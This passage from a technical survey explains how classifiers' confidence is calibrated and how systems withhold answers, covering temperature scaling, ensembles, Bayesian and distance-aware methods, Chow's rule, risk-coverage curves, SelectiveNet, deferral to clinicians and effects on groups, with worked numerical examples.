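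One remedy is to reduce the reward for extra confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which multiplies −ln(p) by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 2, a picture whose correct class already has a probability p of 90% contributes a hundredth of its former loss, so raising p to 99% reduces the loss by much less than before. This made their networks better calibrated, usually with little or no drop in accuracy.

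### Temperature scaling

It is also possible to leave the training alone and correct the confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ (exp(z₁ ÷ T) + … + exp(z_K ÷ T))

A temperature above 1 reduces the differences between the logits and so lowers the confidence. At T = 2, the bird program's logits become 1, 0 and −0.5, and its confidence in "gull" drops from 84.4% to 62.9%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the program's answer and accuracy don't change.

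To find T, developers set aside some labelled examples that played no part in training. They run the trained network on these examples, record the logits, and search for the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. From then on they divide all logits by that temperature. Minimising the same loss can cause overconfidence during training, but it can correct it here because the network gets some of the new examples wrong, and each confident mistake raises the loss sharply. The procedure also adjusts only one number, so it has almost no capacity to memorise the examples.

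The search takes a fraction of a second and works well on data like the training data. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised the error from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Mattei and Loureiro describe a case in which the procedure backfires. If the held-out set is so small that the network happens to get every example right, the loss is lowest as T approaches zero, and the corrected network becomes completely certain of every prediction. As a safeguard, they suggest forbidding any temperature below 1.

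Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With two classes, it preserves the order of the confidence scores across all inputs, so at a given coverage the system still withholds the same cases. With three or more classes, the order can shift slightly. For example, a picture with class probabilities of 62%, 19% and 19% starts with higher confidence than one with 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the first picture's confidence drops to 47% and the second's to 54%, which reverses their order. Nothing in the procedure makes such swaps favour right answers.

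A bigger limitation is that a single temperature applies to every input. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet later. The temperature therefore reflects how overconfident the network is on average with familiar data, and a picture of an apple gets the same correction as a picture of a gull. Researchers have tried to address this, for instance by having a second network choose a temperature for each input. There are also newer corrections such as *TrustMix* (2026), which is designed to stay calibrated on corrupted images after being fitted only on clean ones.

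### Large pretrained models

Most image classifiers now start from a network already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and they do not always show the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study. The amount of pretraining did not explain this. For one model, the calibration error after temperature scaling was about 0.018 whether it had pretrained on 1.3 million pictures or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the design of the network matters more.

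Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in three newer models, which were systematically underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, so a hospital can't rely on calibration results from ordinary web photographs.

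Many developers don't check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) searched 152 papers on large pretrained models for satellite and aerial imagery and found that none reported a calibration measure.

Language models follow a different pattern again. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Further training with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

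Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to training with cross-entropy loss. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss on new text. This improvement is so easy that training should already have made it, provided the model can estimate its own confidence before it starts to write.

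Image classifiers and language models both minimise cross-entropy, but they probably differ in how closely their training data resemble new data, which would reconcile this argument with the account of image classifiers. An image classifier that trains on the same pictures hundreds of times learns to classify them all correctly, so it makes no confident mistakes for the loss to penalise. A language model trains on so much text, and repeats so little of it, that it keeps making mistakes, and the loss penalises each one. On this view, cross-entropy produces well-calibrated probabilities as long as the model still makes mistakes on its training data.

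That protection does not hold in every later use. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three recent families of models that answer questions about medical images and found that all of them were overconfident and that larger versions were no better.

### More confident further from the data

All of these measurements concern inputs that at least resemble the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) regard low confidence on inputs far from that data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they prove that ReLU networks, a very common type, fail to meet it.

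The proof concerns networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit's output is a straight line with one bend, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula in each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, this line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share the same rates, one logit exceeds the rest by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

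A network with one input x and two classes might have logits 2x and −x. The first logit is larger by 3x, so the network's confidence in the first class is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3x)). If all the training data lay near x = 1, the network would be about 0.953 confident there, but about 0.9999 confident at x = 3, where it had no data. The true class at x = 3 could be either one, but the network still applies the formula that fitted the data near x = 1.

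A network can be confident about an unfamiliar input because a logit measures how far the input lies from the decision boundary, the line where the network would switch from one answer to the other. Here the boundary is at x = 0. Distance from the boundary is a sensible guide to confidence within the training data, because cases near it are the most easily confused. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that distance from the training data deserves equal weight. Moving from x = 1 to x = 3 increases both distances, but only distance from the boundary affects the confidence.

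Temperature scaling can't solve this. With T = 2, the lead shrinks from 3x to 1.5x, but the confidence at x = 3 is still 98.9%. At any fixed temperature, confidence still approaches 100% as x grows, only more slowly. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because confidence on a sufficiently distant input will exceed any threshold below 100%.

Softmax only partly explains this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, an older design, becomes uncertain far from its training data. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

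How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether inputs can be that far from the training data. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training set, and Hein and colleagues note that their result does not directly apply to images. The theorem is more worrying for measurements without a fixed range. If a clerk enters a blood glucose value in milligrams per decilitre where the network expects millimoles per litre, the number is 18 times too large, and the network may respond with extreme confidence.

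The argument also applies less well to many newer networks, which include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in an idealised network of infinite width, one such step keeps the average output within fixed limits however extreme the input. In small experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off. But confidence can still be high when the logits are limited. If one logit's lead levels off at 6, for example, the confidence levels off at 99.8%.

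Since adjusting the output could not solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They filled half of each batch with noise images and penalised the network for preferring any class on them. The network remained overconfident on images very similar to the noise, so in a stronger version they searched around each noise image for the variation that produced the highest confidence and trained on that instead. This also lowered confidence on pictures from unrelated datasets. The method makes training slower, and someone has to decide in advance what kind of noise should represent unfamiliar inputs.

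### Noisy data and too little data

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, as when a distant white bird could be a gull or a tern and even an expert with unlimited practice could not tell which. Researchers call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. The network may also have seen too few similar examples in training, as with a species that was absent from its training set. This is called epistemic or model uncertainty. Training on more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

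A closer photograph would help a classifier identify a distant bird, but not a species missing from its training data. A softmax output of 50% gull and 50% tern could come from either kind of uncertainty.

The usual way to separate them is to compare several plausible networks. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) gives the formula, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

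model uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose four networks each give the distant bird a 50% chance of being a gull and a 50% chance of being a tern. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the model uncertainty is 0. For another picture, two of the networks are 99% sure of a gull and two are 99% sure of a tern. The average is again an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the model uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The networks disagree because their training data did not determine the answer.

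### Disagreement between networks

Deep ensembles are the most direct way to make this comparison. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to more elaborate statistical techniques. The drawback is that five networks take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to run.

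Ensembles also rely on the networks disagreeing where data are scarce, and nothing guarantees that they will. All the networks learn from the same pictures, so they may respond alike to inputs those pictures don't cover, much as the rules and the self-model of an expert system could share their authors' blind spots. For example, three networks with a single input x might score the first of two classes higher by x, 2x and 3x. At x = 1, within the familiar data, their confidences are 73%, 88% and 95%, so they visibly disagree. At x = 10, far from that data, all three are above 99.99%, and the ensemble looks more certain than it did at x = 1.

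Ulmer and Cinà prove that, under mild conditions, the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks settles at a fixed level as an input moves away from the data in one dimension. That level need not be low, since networks that favour different classes will keep disagreeing, but a good warning signal would keep rising with distance.

### A range of weights instead of a single value

Bayesian methods replace each learned weight with a probability distribution over the values that fit the training data. A prediction is an average over the possible networks, with the better-fitting ones counting for more. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the input through the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time.

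Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a rough Bayesian approximation can be enough to counter overconfidence far from the data, even if it covers only the last layer and leaves all other weights at single values. In the one-input example, the first class led by 3x. Suppose the data leave that slope uncertain, and its possible values follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 3. About 84% of the curve lies above zero and favours the first class, while the other 16% favours the second. As x grows, each possible network's confidence in the class it favours approaches 100%, so the average confidence in the first class approaches 84% instead of 100%.

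This is an improvement, but 84% is still far from the even split that would express ignorance. The ceiling also depends on the familiar data. If plentiful examples near x = 1 narrowed the standard deviation to 1, the ceiling would rise to 99.9%, even with no new examples at x = 3. Treating only the last layer this way takes little computation and memory. Distributions over more of the weights can represent the uncertainty more faithfully, but they require more of both.

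### Layers that measure distance

Ensembles and Bayesian averages detect unfamiliar inputs indirectly, through disagreement between models, while a distance-aware network is designed to track how far an input is from the training examples. The best-known design, SNGP, comes from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and makes two changes to an ordinary classifier. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as an input moves away from the training examples, and a large variance pulls the probabilities towards an even split. It also limits the size of the weights in the hidden layers (spectral normalisation), so that very different inputs are less likely to end up close together at the last layer.

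SNGP needs only one network and one pass per input, so it adds little to the time an answer takes, whereas ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need several passes. Most of the extra computation happens during training, when SNGP must renormalise the hidden layers at every step and update a table whose size grows with the square of the last hidden layer's width.

Improving calibration on unfamiliar inputs can worsen it on ordinary ones. Lehmann and colleagues added a Gaussian-process layer to pretrained networks for satellite images, leaving the networks unchanged. The layer roughly halved the calibration error on images with heavy simulated cloud but tripled it on clear ones. An operator whose images are mostly clear might reasonably choose not to use it.

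The last layer can measure distance only between the internal representations it receives, not between the original pictures. A network that has learned to ignore a feature of its input will give nearly the same representation to two pictures that differ only in that feature, however unfamiliar one of them is. Lehmann and colleagues found signs of this in networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery. When cloud or other corruption degraded a picture, these networks' representations moved less than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. But the representations lost just as much of the information needed for the task, and the classifiers built on them remained overconfident.

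## Letting a model decline to answer

Ensembles, Bayesian averages and distance-aware layers all produce scores, but someone has to decide how low a score must be before the system withholds its answer. Researchers call withholding answers in this way selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1957, in a paper on machines that recognise characters, and returned to it in 1970. His rule and most of the methods that followed assume that new cases resemble the ones developers used to build and tune the system.

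### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and referring the case to someone else costs c. If the system's most likely class has probability p, answering with that class will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Any other class is less likely to be right and would cost more. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no greater than c:

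answer if p ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise refer

Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a referral has a penalty of c = 0.2, meaning that the operator considers one error as bad as five referrals. The threshold for answering is then a top probability of 80%. At 90%, answering has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the system should answer. At 70%, the expected penalty of answering is 0.3, so the system should refer the case for the lower penalty of 0.2.

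Chow's rule uses the stated probabilities directly, so it needs them to be calibrated, unlike a policy of withholding the 150 least confident answers. System B from the earlier example gave 850 answers a confidence of 99% and the other 150 a confidence of 95%. Both figures exceed 80%, so under the rule the system would answer all 1,000 cases and make 100 errors, for a loss of 100. After recalibration, the second group has a confidence of 46.7%, so the system refers those cases. The loss falls to 50, made up of 20 for the remaining errors and 150 × 0.2 = 30 for the referrals.

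*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the result that the largest class probability is the best possible score if the probabilities are calibrated. This requires stronger calibration than a low ECE guarantees, because the top probability must reflect everything the input reveals about the case. System A, with its constant 90%, had an ECE of zero, but the rule would answer everything and incur the full penalty of 100. If the inputs contain clues to which answers are wrong, a better system could use them.

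Sarkar and colleagues study tasks where no such probability exists. A program that captions photographs does not choose from a fixed list, so it has no complete set of class probabilities to compare. Their method uses a second model to score how well the caption matches the picture, then compares that score with the scores of other possible captions. Chow's threshold does not apply directly to a similarity score, but an operator can still withhold the captions with the lowest scores.

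The rule also changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 1 unit of harm, a false alarm as 0.1 and a referral to a doctor as 0.05. If the probability of cancer is q, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of q, and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 0.1 × (1 − q). To minimize expected harm, the program should report "healthy" when q is at most 5%, report "cancer" when q is at least 50%, and refer everyone in between. No single confidence threshold could produce this policy, because the program would refer a patient with a 94% chance of being healthy but report cancer for a patient with a 51% chance of having it.

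In many applications nobody knows how to weigh a wrong answer against a declined one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad either a handover or a mistake would be. They prefer to set an error rate and measure how many cases the system can answer within it. This avoids putting numbers on the two outcomes, but choosing an acceptable error rate still involves judging how bad they are.

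### A risk-coverage curve from ten cases

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible threshold. To draw one, developers run the system on labelled examples, sort its answers from most to least confident, and lower the threshold one case at a time. Here are ten invented cases, three of which the system gets wrong:

| Confidence of the case | Answer | Coverage if the threshold is here | Errors so far | Selective risk |
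|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

The curve plots the last column against coverage. An operator who can accept one error in six could set the threshold at 0.74, and the system would answer seven cases. Answering fewer cases can raise the error rate. Moving the threshold from 0.74 to 0.92 withholds three right answers but keeps the confident error, so the error rate rises from 14.3% to 25%.

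The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. With ten cases, it is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.153. If the confidence scores were random, the expected risk would be 30% at every coverage and the area would be 0.30. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, but the area would still be 0.065 because the system makes those errors when it answers everything.

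Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that one can also read the area as an error rate in which some errors count more than others. In the table, the error at 0.92 affects the risk in seven rows and contributes 0.110 to the area, while the errors at 0.66 and 0.51 contribute only 0.034 and 0.010. If the most confident answer had been wrong, it would have contributed 0.293, about 29 times as much as an error in last place.

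That weighting may be too steep. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that selective risk suits a single operating point but not an average over many thresholds. Its alternative, generalized risk, divides the number of silent failures by all cases instead of only the answered ones. In the table, generalized risk is 10% after the first error, 20% after the second and 30% after the third. The area under that curve is 0.11, and an error in first place counts ten times as much as one in last place. Both measures still average over thresholds that no operator would choose. A hospital that must answer at least 80% of its cases should compare systems at 80% coverage and above.

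### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that looks good on labelled examples may do worse on new cases, partly because the developer chose it for doing well on those examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm allows for this. The user specifies a target error rate, such as 2%, and a small probability δ of missing it, such as 0.1%. The algorithm then looks for the lowest threshold that meets the target with the required certainty:

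1. Run the trained classifier on m labelled examples that it did not see in training, and sort them by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold. Count the examples at or above it and the errors among them.
3. Use the two counts to calculate an upper limit, b, on the true error rate above this threshold.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, so as to answer more cases. If not, try a higher one. Each trial halves the range that remains.
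5. Stop after about log₂ m trials, and return the last threshold with its limit.

The third step accounts for luck. If the system answered n examples and made k errors, b is the error rate at which a result that good would have a probability of only δ:

sum over j from 0 to k of (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

If the classifier makes no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For δ = 0.001, the limit is 6.7% with 100 examples and 0.7% with 1,000. A developer with only 100 labelled examples therefore cannot guarantee a 2% error rate at this level of certainty, however good the classifier is.

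Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will, by chance, look better than it is. The algorithm compensates by dividing δ by the number of trials. With 25,000 examples there are 15 trials, so the algorithm uses δ/15 for each, which keeps the probability that any of the limits is wrong below δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest softmax probability as their confidence score. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, but that did not matter because the algorithm uses only their ranking. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, scoring each answer by how much it varied between runs. The two scores did about equally well on small photographs. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, the model's error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

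Their best-known result used ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on ImageNet's "top-5" task, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 59.35% of the test pictures and got 1.89% of those wrong. When the network had only one guess, it answered 25.9% of the pictures at the same target. These 2017 results are mainly of historical interest, as evidence that a simple threshold could bring a network's error rate down to a chosen level.

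The printed guarantee may be slightly too strong. At the chosen threshold, the network made about 269 errors on roughly 14,850 answered examples. For those counts, with δ divided among 15 trials, the formula gives a limit of about 2.3%, not the printed 2.00%. The test result is compatible with either limit, and the discrepancy does not affect the reasoning behind the algorithm.

The guarantee applies to the average over answered cases, so a 2% error rate could mean 1% on most patients and 20% on a small group. It also doesn't ensure any minimum coverage. If the confidence scores rank answers badly, the algorithm may have to withhold nearly every answer to meet the target, and System A could not get its error rate below 10% at any threshold. The proof also requires the labelled examples and future cases to come from the same distribution.

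An operator may care more about coverage than about the error rate. A clinic, for example, may have only enough doctors to review a quarter of its scans. The threshold should again come from examples the network has not trained on. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) set softmax thresholds on the training pictures to answer 75% of cases, but the system answered only 64% of the test pictures, because networks are more confident about pictures they have trained on. Setting the threshold on fresh examples corrects this, and the examples need no labels because coverage depends only on the scores. By their formula, 5,000 examples are enough to bring coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

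### Learning when to decline

Setting a threshold after training doesn't change the classifier, which was trained to get every case right. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare two students preparing for an exam that lets them choose five questions out of ten. One revises the five easiest topics and the other revises all ten, and the first will probably do better. Similarly, if a network is allowed to skip a fifth of its cases, its training could focus on the rest.

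SelectiveNet puts this into practice by giving one network three outputs. The first predicts the class. The second produces a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to answer. During training, the network minimises the loss on the cases it selects, plus a penalty for selecting too few:

penalty = 32 × (target coverage − actual coverage)², or zero if the actual coverage is high enough

If the target is 80% and the network selects 70% of the pictures, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Without the penalty, the network could reduce its loss by selecting only a few very easy ones.

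The third output also predicts the class, but it has to learn from every picture, and developers discard it after training. It is there because the network has not yet learned which pictures are easy when training starts. If the network ignored a fifth of the pictures from the outset, it could leave out the wrong fifth and never learn the features needed to correct that choice.

On photographs in ten categories, SelectiveNet did better than a softmax threshold on an ordinary network with the same main structure:

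| Coverage | Error with SelectiveNet | Error with a softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

When answering 80% of the 10,000 test pictures, a network trained for that coverage level makes about 69 errors, compared with about 84 for an ordinary network with a threshold. But developers have to train a separate network for each coverage level, whereas they can move the threshold on an ordinary network at any time.

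The comparison does not show that the selecting output caused the improvement, because joint training also changes the classifier, and a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors at any coverage. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two effects and concluded that methods of this kind did better because their classifiers generalised better, not because of their selection mechanisms. When they kept the trained classifiers but selected cases by the ordinary classification scores, error rates fell at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, without extra computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, reach a similar conclusion about language models trained to abstain.

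Even the overall advantage of joint training is unreliable. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods. On one dataset, at a target coverage of 90%, the error rate was 7.1% for SelectiveNet, 6.8% for SelectiveNet with softmax selection, and 6.4% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. Each figure has an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, so the three are hard to tell apart. A developer should probably try the plain threshold first and adopt a more complicated method only if it performs better on their data.

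### How far a classifier is from a perfect selector

If the selection mechanism is seldom what separates good systems from bad ones, something else must limit them. Rabanser and Papernot approach this by comparing each classifier with a perfect selector, which answers all the cases the classifier gets right before any that it gets wrong. Suppose the classifier has an accuracy of a when it answers everything. At coverage c, the perfect selector's accuracy is

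100% if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c if c > a

The system in the ten-case table has a = 0.7. A perfect selector would make no errors up to 70% coverage and would have an accuracy of 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 87.5% at 80% coverage. The system's accuracy there is 75%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The gap averages 8.8 points over all ten coverage levels, which is also the difference between the two areas calculated earlier.

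Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap cannot exceed the sum of five terms, each with a different cause:

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not determine the right answer, or the labels are unreliable | Repeated labelling, and training that tolerates wrong labels |
| Limited classifier | The network is too simple to learn the pattern | A larger or pretrained network |
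| Ranking error | Some answers likely to be wrong score higher than answers likely to be right | Ensembles, or a component that learns to predict errors |
| Small samples | Chance affects the threshold and the measured accuracy | More held-out examples |
| Practical slack | Training stopped short of the best weights, or the data changed | Better optimisation, and adaptation to the new data |

The first row shows why even an ideal system may have a gap. If every one of System A's cases really had a 10% chance of error, with nothing in the inputs to distinguish them, its constant score of 90% would be the best possible, and no method could improve the ranking. A perfect selector would still get every answer right up to 90% coverage, because it chooses cases by their actual outcomes. The 10-point gap up to that coverage would come entirely from noise.

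The ranking term compares the system with a more realistic benchmark, which selects answers using each one's probability of being right but not the actual outcome. It is the average of those probabilities over the answers the benchmark would accept, minus the average over the answers the system accepts. If, at 80% coverage, the answers selected by the benchmark would be right 96% of the time and those selected by the system are right 93% of the time, the ranking term is 3 points.

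Temperature scaling hardly changes the order of the cases, so it can improve calibration while leaving this term almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against some other corrections, such as histogram binning, which gives every answer in a bin the same new score, so the system has to choose among those answers at random.

Their measurements include a small network that had to identify 196 models of car. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a 2025 thesis that covers the same experiments, gives the figures. The gap here is the average shortfall in accuracy over all coverage levels:

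| Method, small network | ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.058 | 0.166 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.025 | 0.159 |

Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than three quarters but left the gap unchanged. The ensemble had the same ECE but a smaller gap, because averaging several networks can move a case up or down the ranking. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training, produced a network that was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled one but better at selection. A buyer who compared these systems by ECE alone could therefore choose one that is worse at selection.

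None of the methods helped as much as a better network. In the same tables in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), an 18-layer network with an ordinary softmax score had a gap of 0.030, about a sixth of the small network's. This fits what Feng and colleagues found about SelectiveNet. But a better network improves several of the five terms at once, which makes the breakdown harder to use. The terms give an upper limit on the gap rather than adding up to it, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that an improvement is difficult to assign to one of them.

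They do offer a test for ranking error. A developer trains a second, small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether its answer is wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score does not use. On photographs in ten categories, the second network did barely better than the confidence scores. With 100 categories, it improved noticeably on the softmax score, with or without temperature scaling, but not on the ensemble. On the cars, it added little to the ensemble but more to the other scores.

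Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, so there is demand for methods that improve the ranking with less. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) use the intermediate versions of a network that training already produces, and report better results than earlier methods on standard tests.

### Handing the case to a person

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, as though the person who receives the case were equally reliable on all of them. Doctors make mistakes too, and some scans are harder for them than others. A more realistic cost of referral is the doctor's chance of error on the case in question plus a charge for her time, t:

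answer if 1 − p ≤ (doctor's chance of error) + t

If t is 0.02, the program should sometimes answer when it is unsure and refer when it is confident. On one scan, the program has a 30% chance of being wrong and the doctor a 35% chance. The expected loss is 0.30 for answering and 0.37 for referring, so the program should answer even though it is only 70% confident. On another scan, the program has a 10% chance of being wrong and the doctor a 1% chance. The expected loss is 0.10 for answering and 0.03 for referring, so the program should refer the case even though it is 90% confident. A confidence threshold between 70% and 90% would get both cases wrong.

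*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the term "learning to defer" for methods that take account of the expert in this way. The training data must record the expert's decision on each case as well as the correct answer, so the system can learn where the expert is reliable. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together then allows the classifier to concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult.

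Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC learns from past cases for which the hospital has the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It uses them to estimate at which scores the software is more reliable than the clinician. For a new scan, it uses only the software's score to decide whether to accept the software's result or defer to a clinician.

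In a British breast-screening programme, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms while missing the same proportion of cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial programs, again without missing more cases.

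These results come from past cases and the opinions clinicians recorded at the time. They are good evidence that the software and the clinicians erred on different scans, and that the software's score could help identify which scans each got wrong. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a working clinic. A clinician who sees only the deferred scans will see a higher proportion of difficult ones, and may become more careful, more tired or more inclined to suspect cancer. CoDoC's estimates of clinicians' reliability would then be out of date.

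### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can raise a system's overall accuracy while making it less accurate for some of the people it serves. Suppose a program handles 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the operator introduces a confidence threshold:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 91.5% |
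| Cases above the threshold | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 792 of 800 (99%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 96.7% |

Overall accuracy improves by about five points. But the program is now wrong on half of the minority cases it answers, and the gap between the groups has grown from 35 points to 49. It also refers 60% of the minority and only 11% of the majority, so if referral means a long wait, the minority does most of the waiting.

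In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) report that abstention generally improved average accuracy across five collections of images and texts, but often widened existing differences between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system withheld more answers. The effect was especially likely when the classifier relied on a misleading clue. One of the collections contains water birds photographed mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. A network can learn to identify a bird by its background, and will then be confidently wrong about a water bird in a wood.

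Jones and colleagues also proved when abstention helps a group, for two-class classifiers whose scores for that group follow a common symmetric pattern. It helps if the classifier is right about the group more than half the time before abstaining. If the classifier is right less than half the time, abstention hurts the group, because the confident answers are mostly errors and raising the threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. When they instead trained classifiers to have similar accuracy on every group before any abstention, withholding answers improved accuracy for all the groups.

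That remedy requires the developer to know which groups matter and to have them marked in the data. Where this is possible, Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap to a perfect selector separately for each group and documenting what happens to the cases a system declines. They also warn that an institution could use the system's uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it would prefer not to serve.

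## What changed data do to confidence and abstention

Developers set temperatures and abstention thresholds using held-out examples and assume that later cases will resemble them. That assumption can fail when a camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or users start asking about a different subject. Researchers have measured how such changes affect confidence scores, mostly by damaging test data in known amounts.

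### Corruption in graded steps

Ovadia and colleagues published the founding benchmark in 2019. For photographs, they used two standard collections, CIFAR-10 with ten categories and ImageNet with a thousand. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths, producing 80 damaged copies of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could measure accuracy and calibration on every copy.

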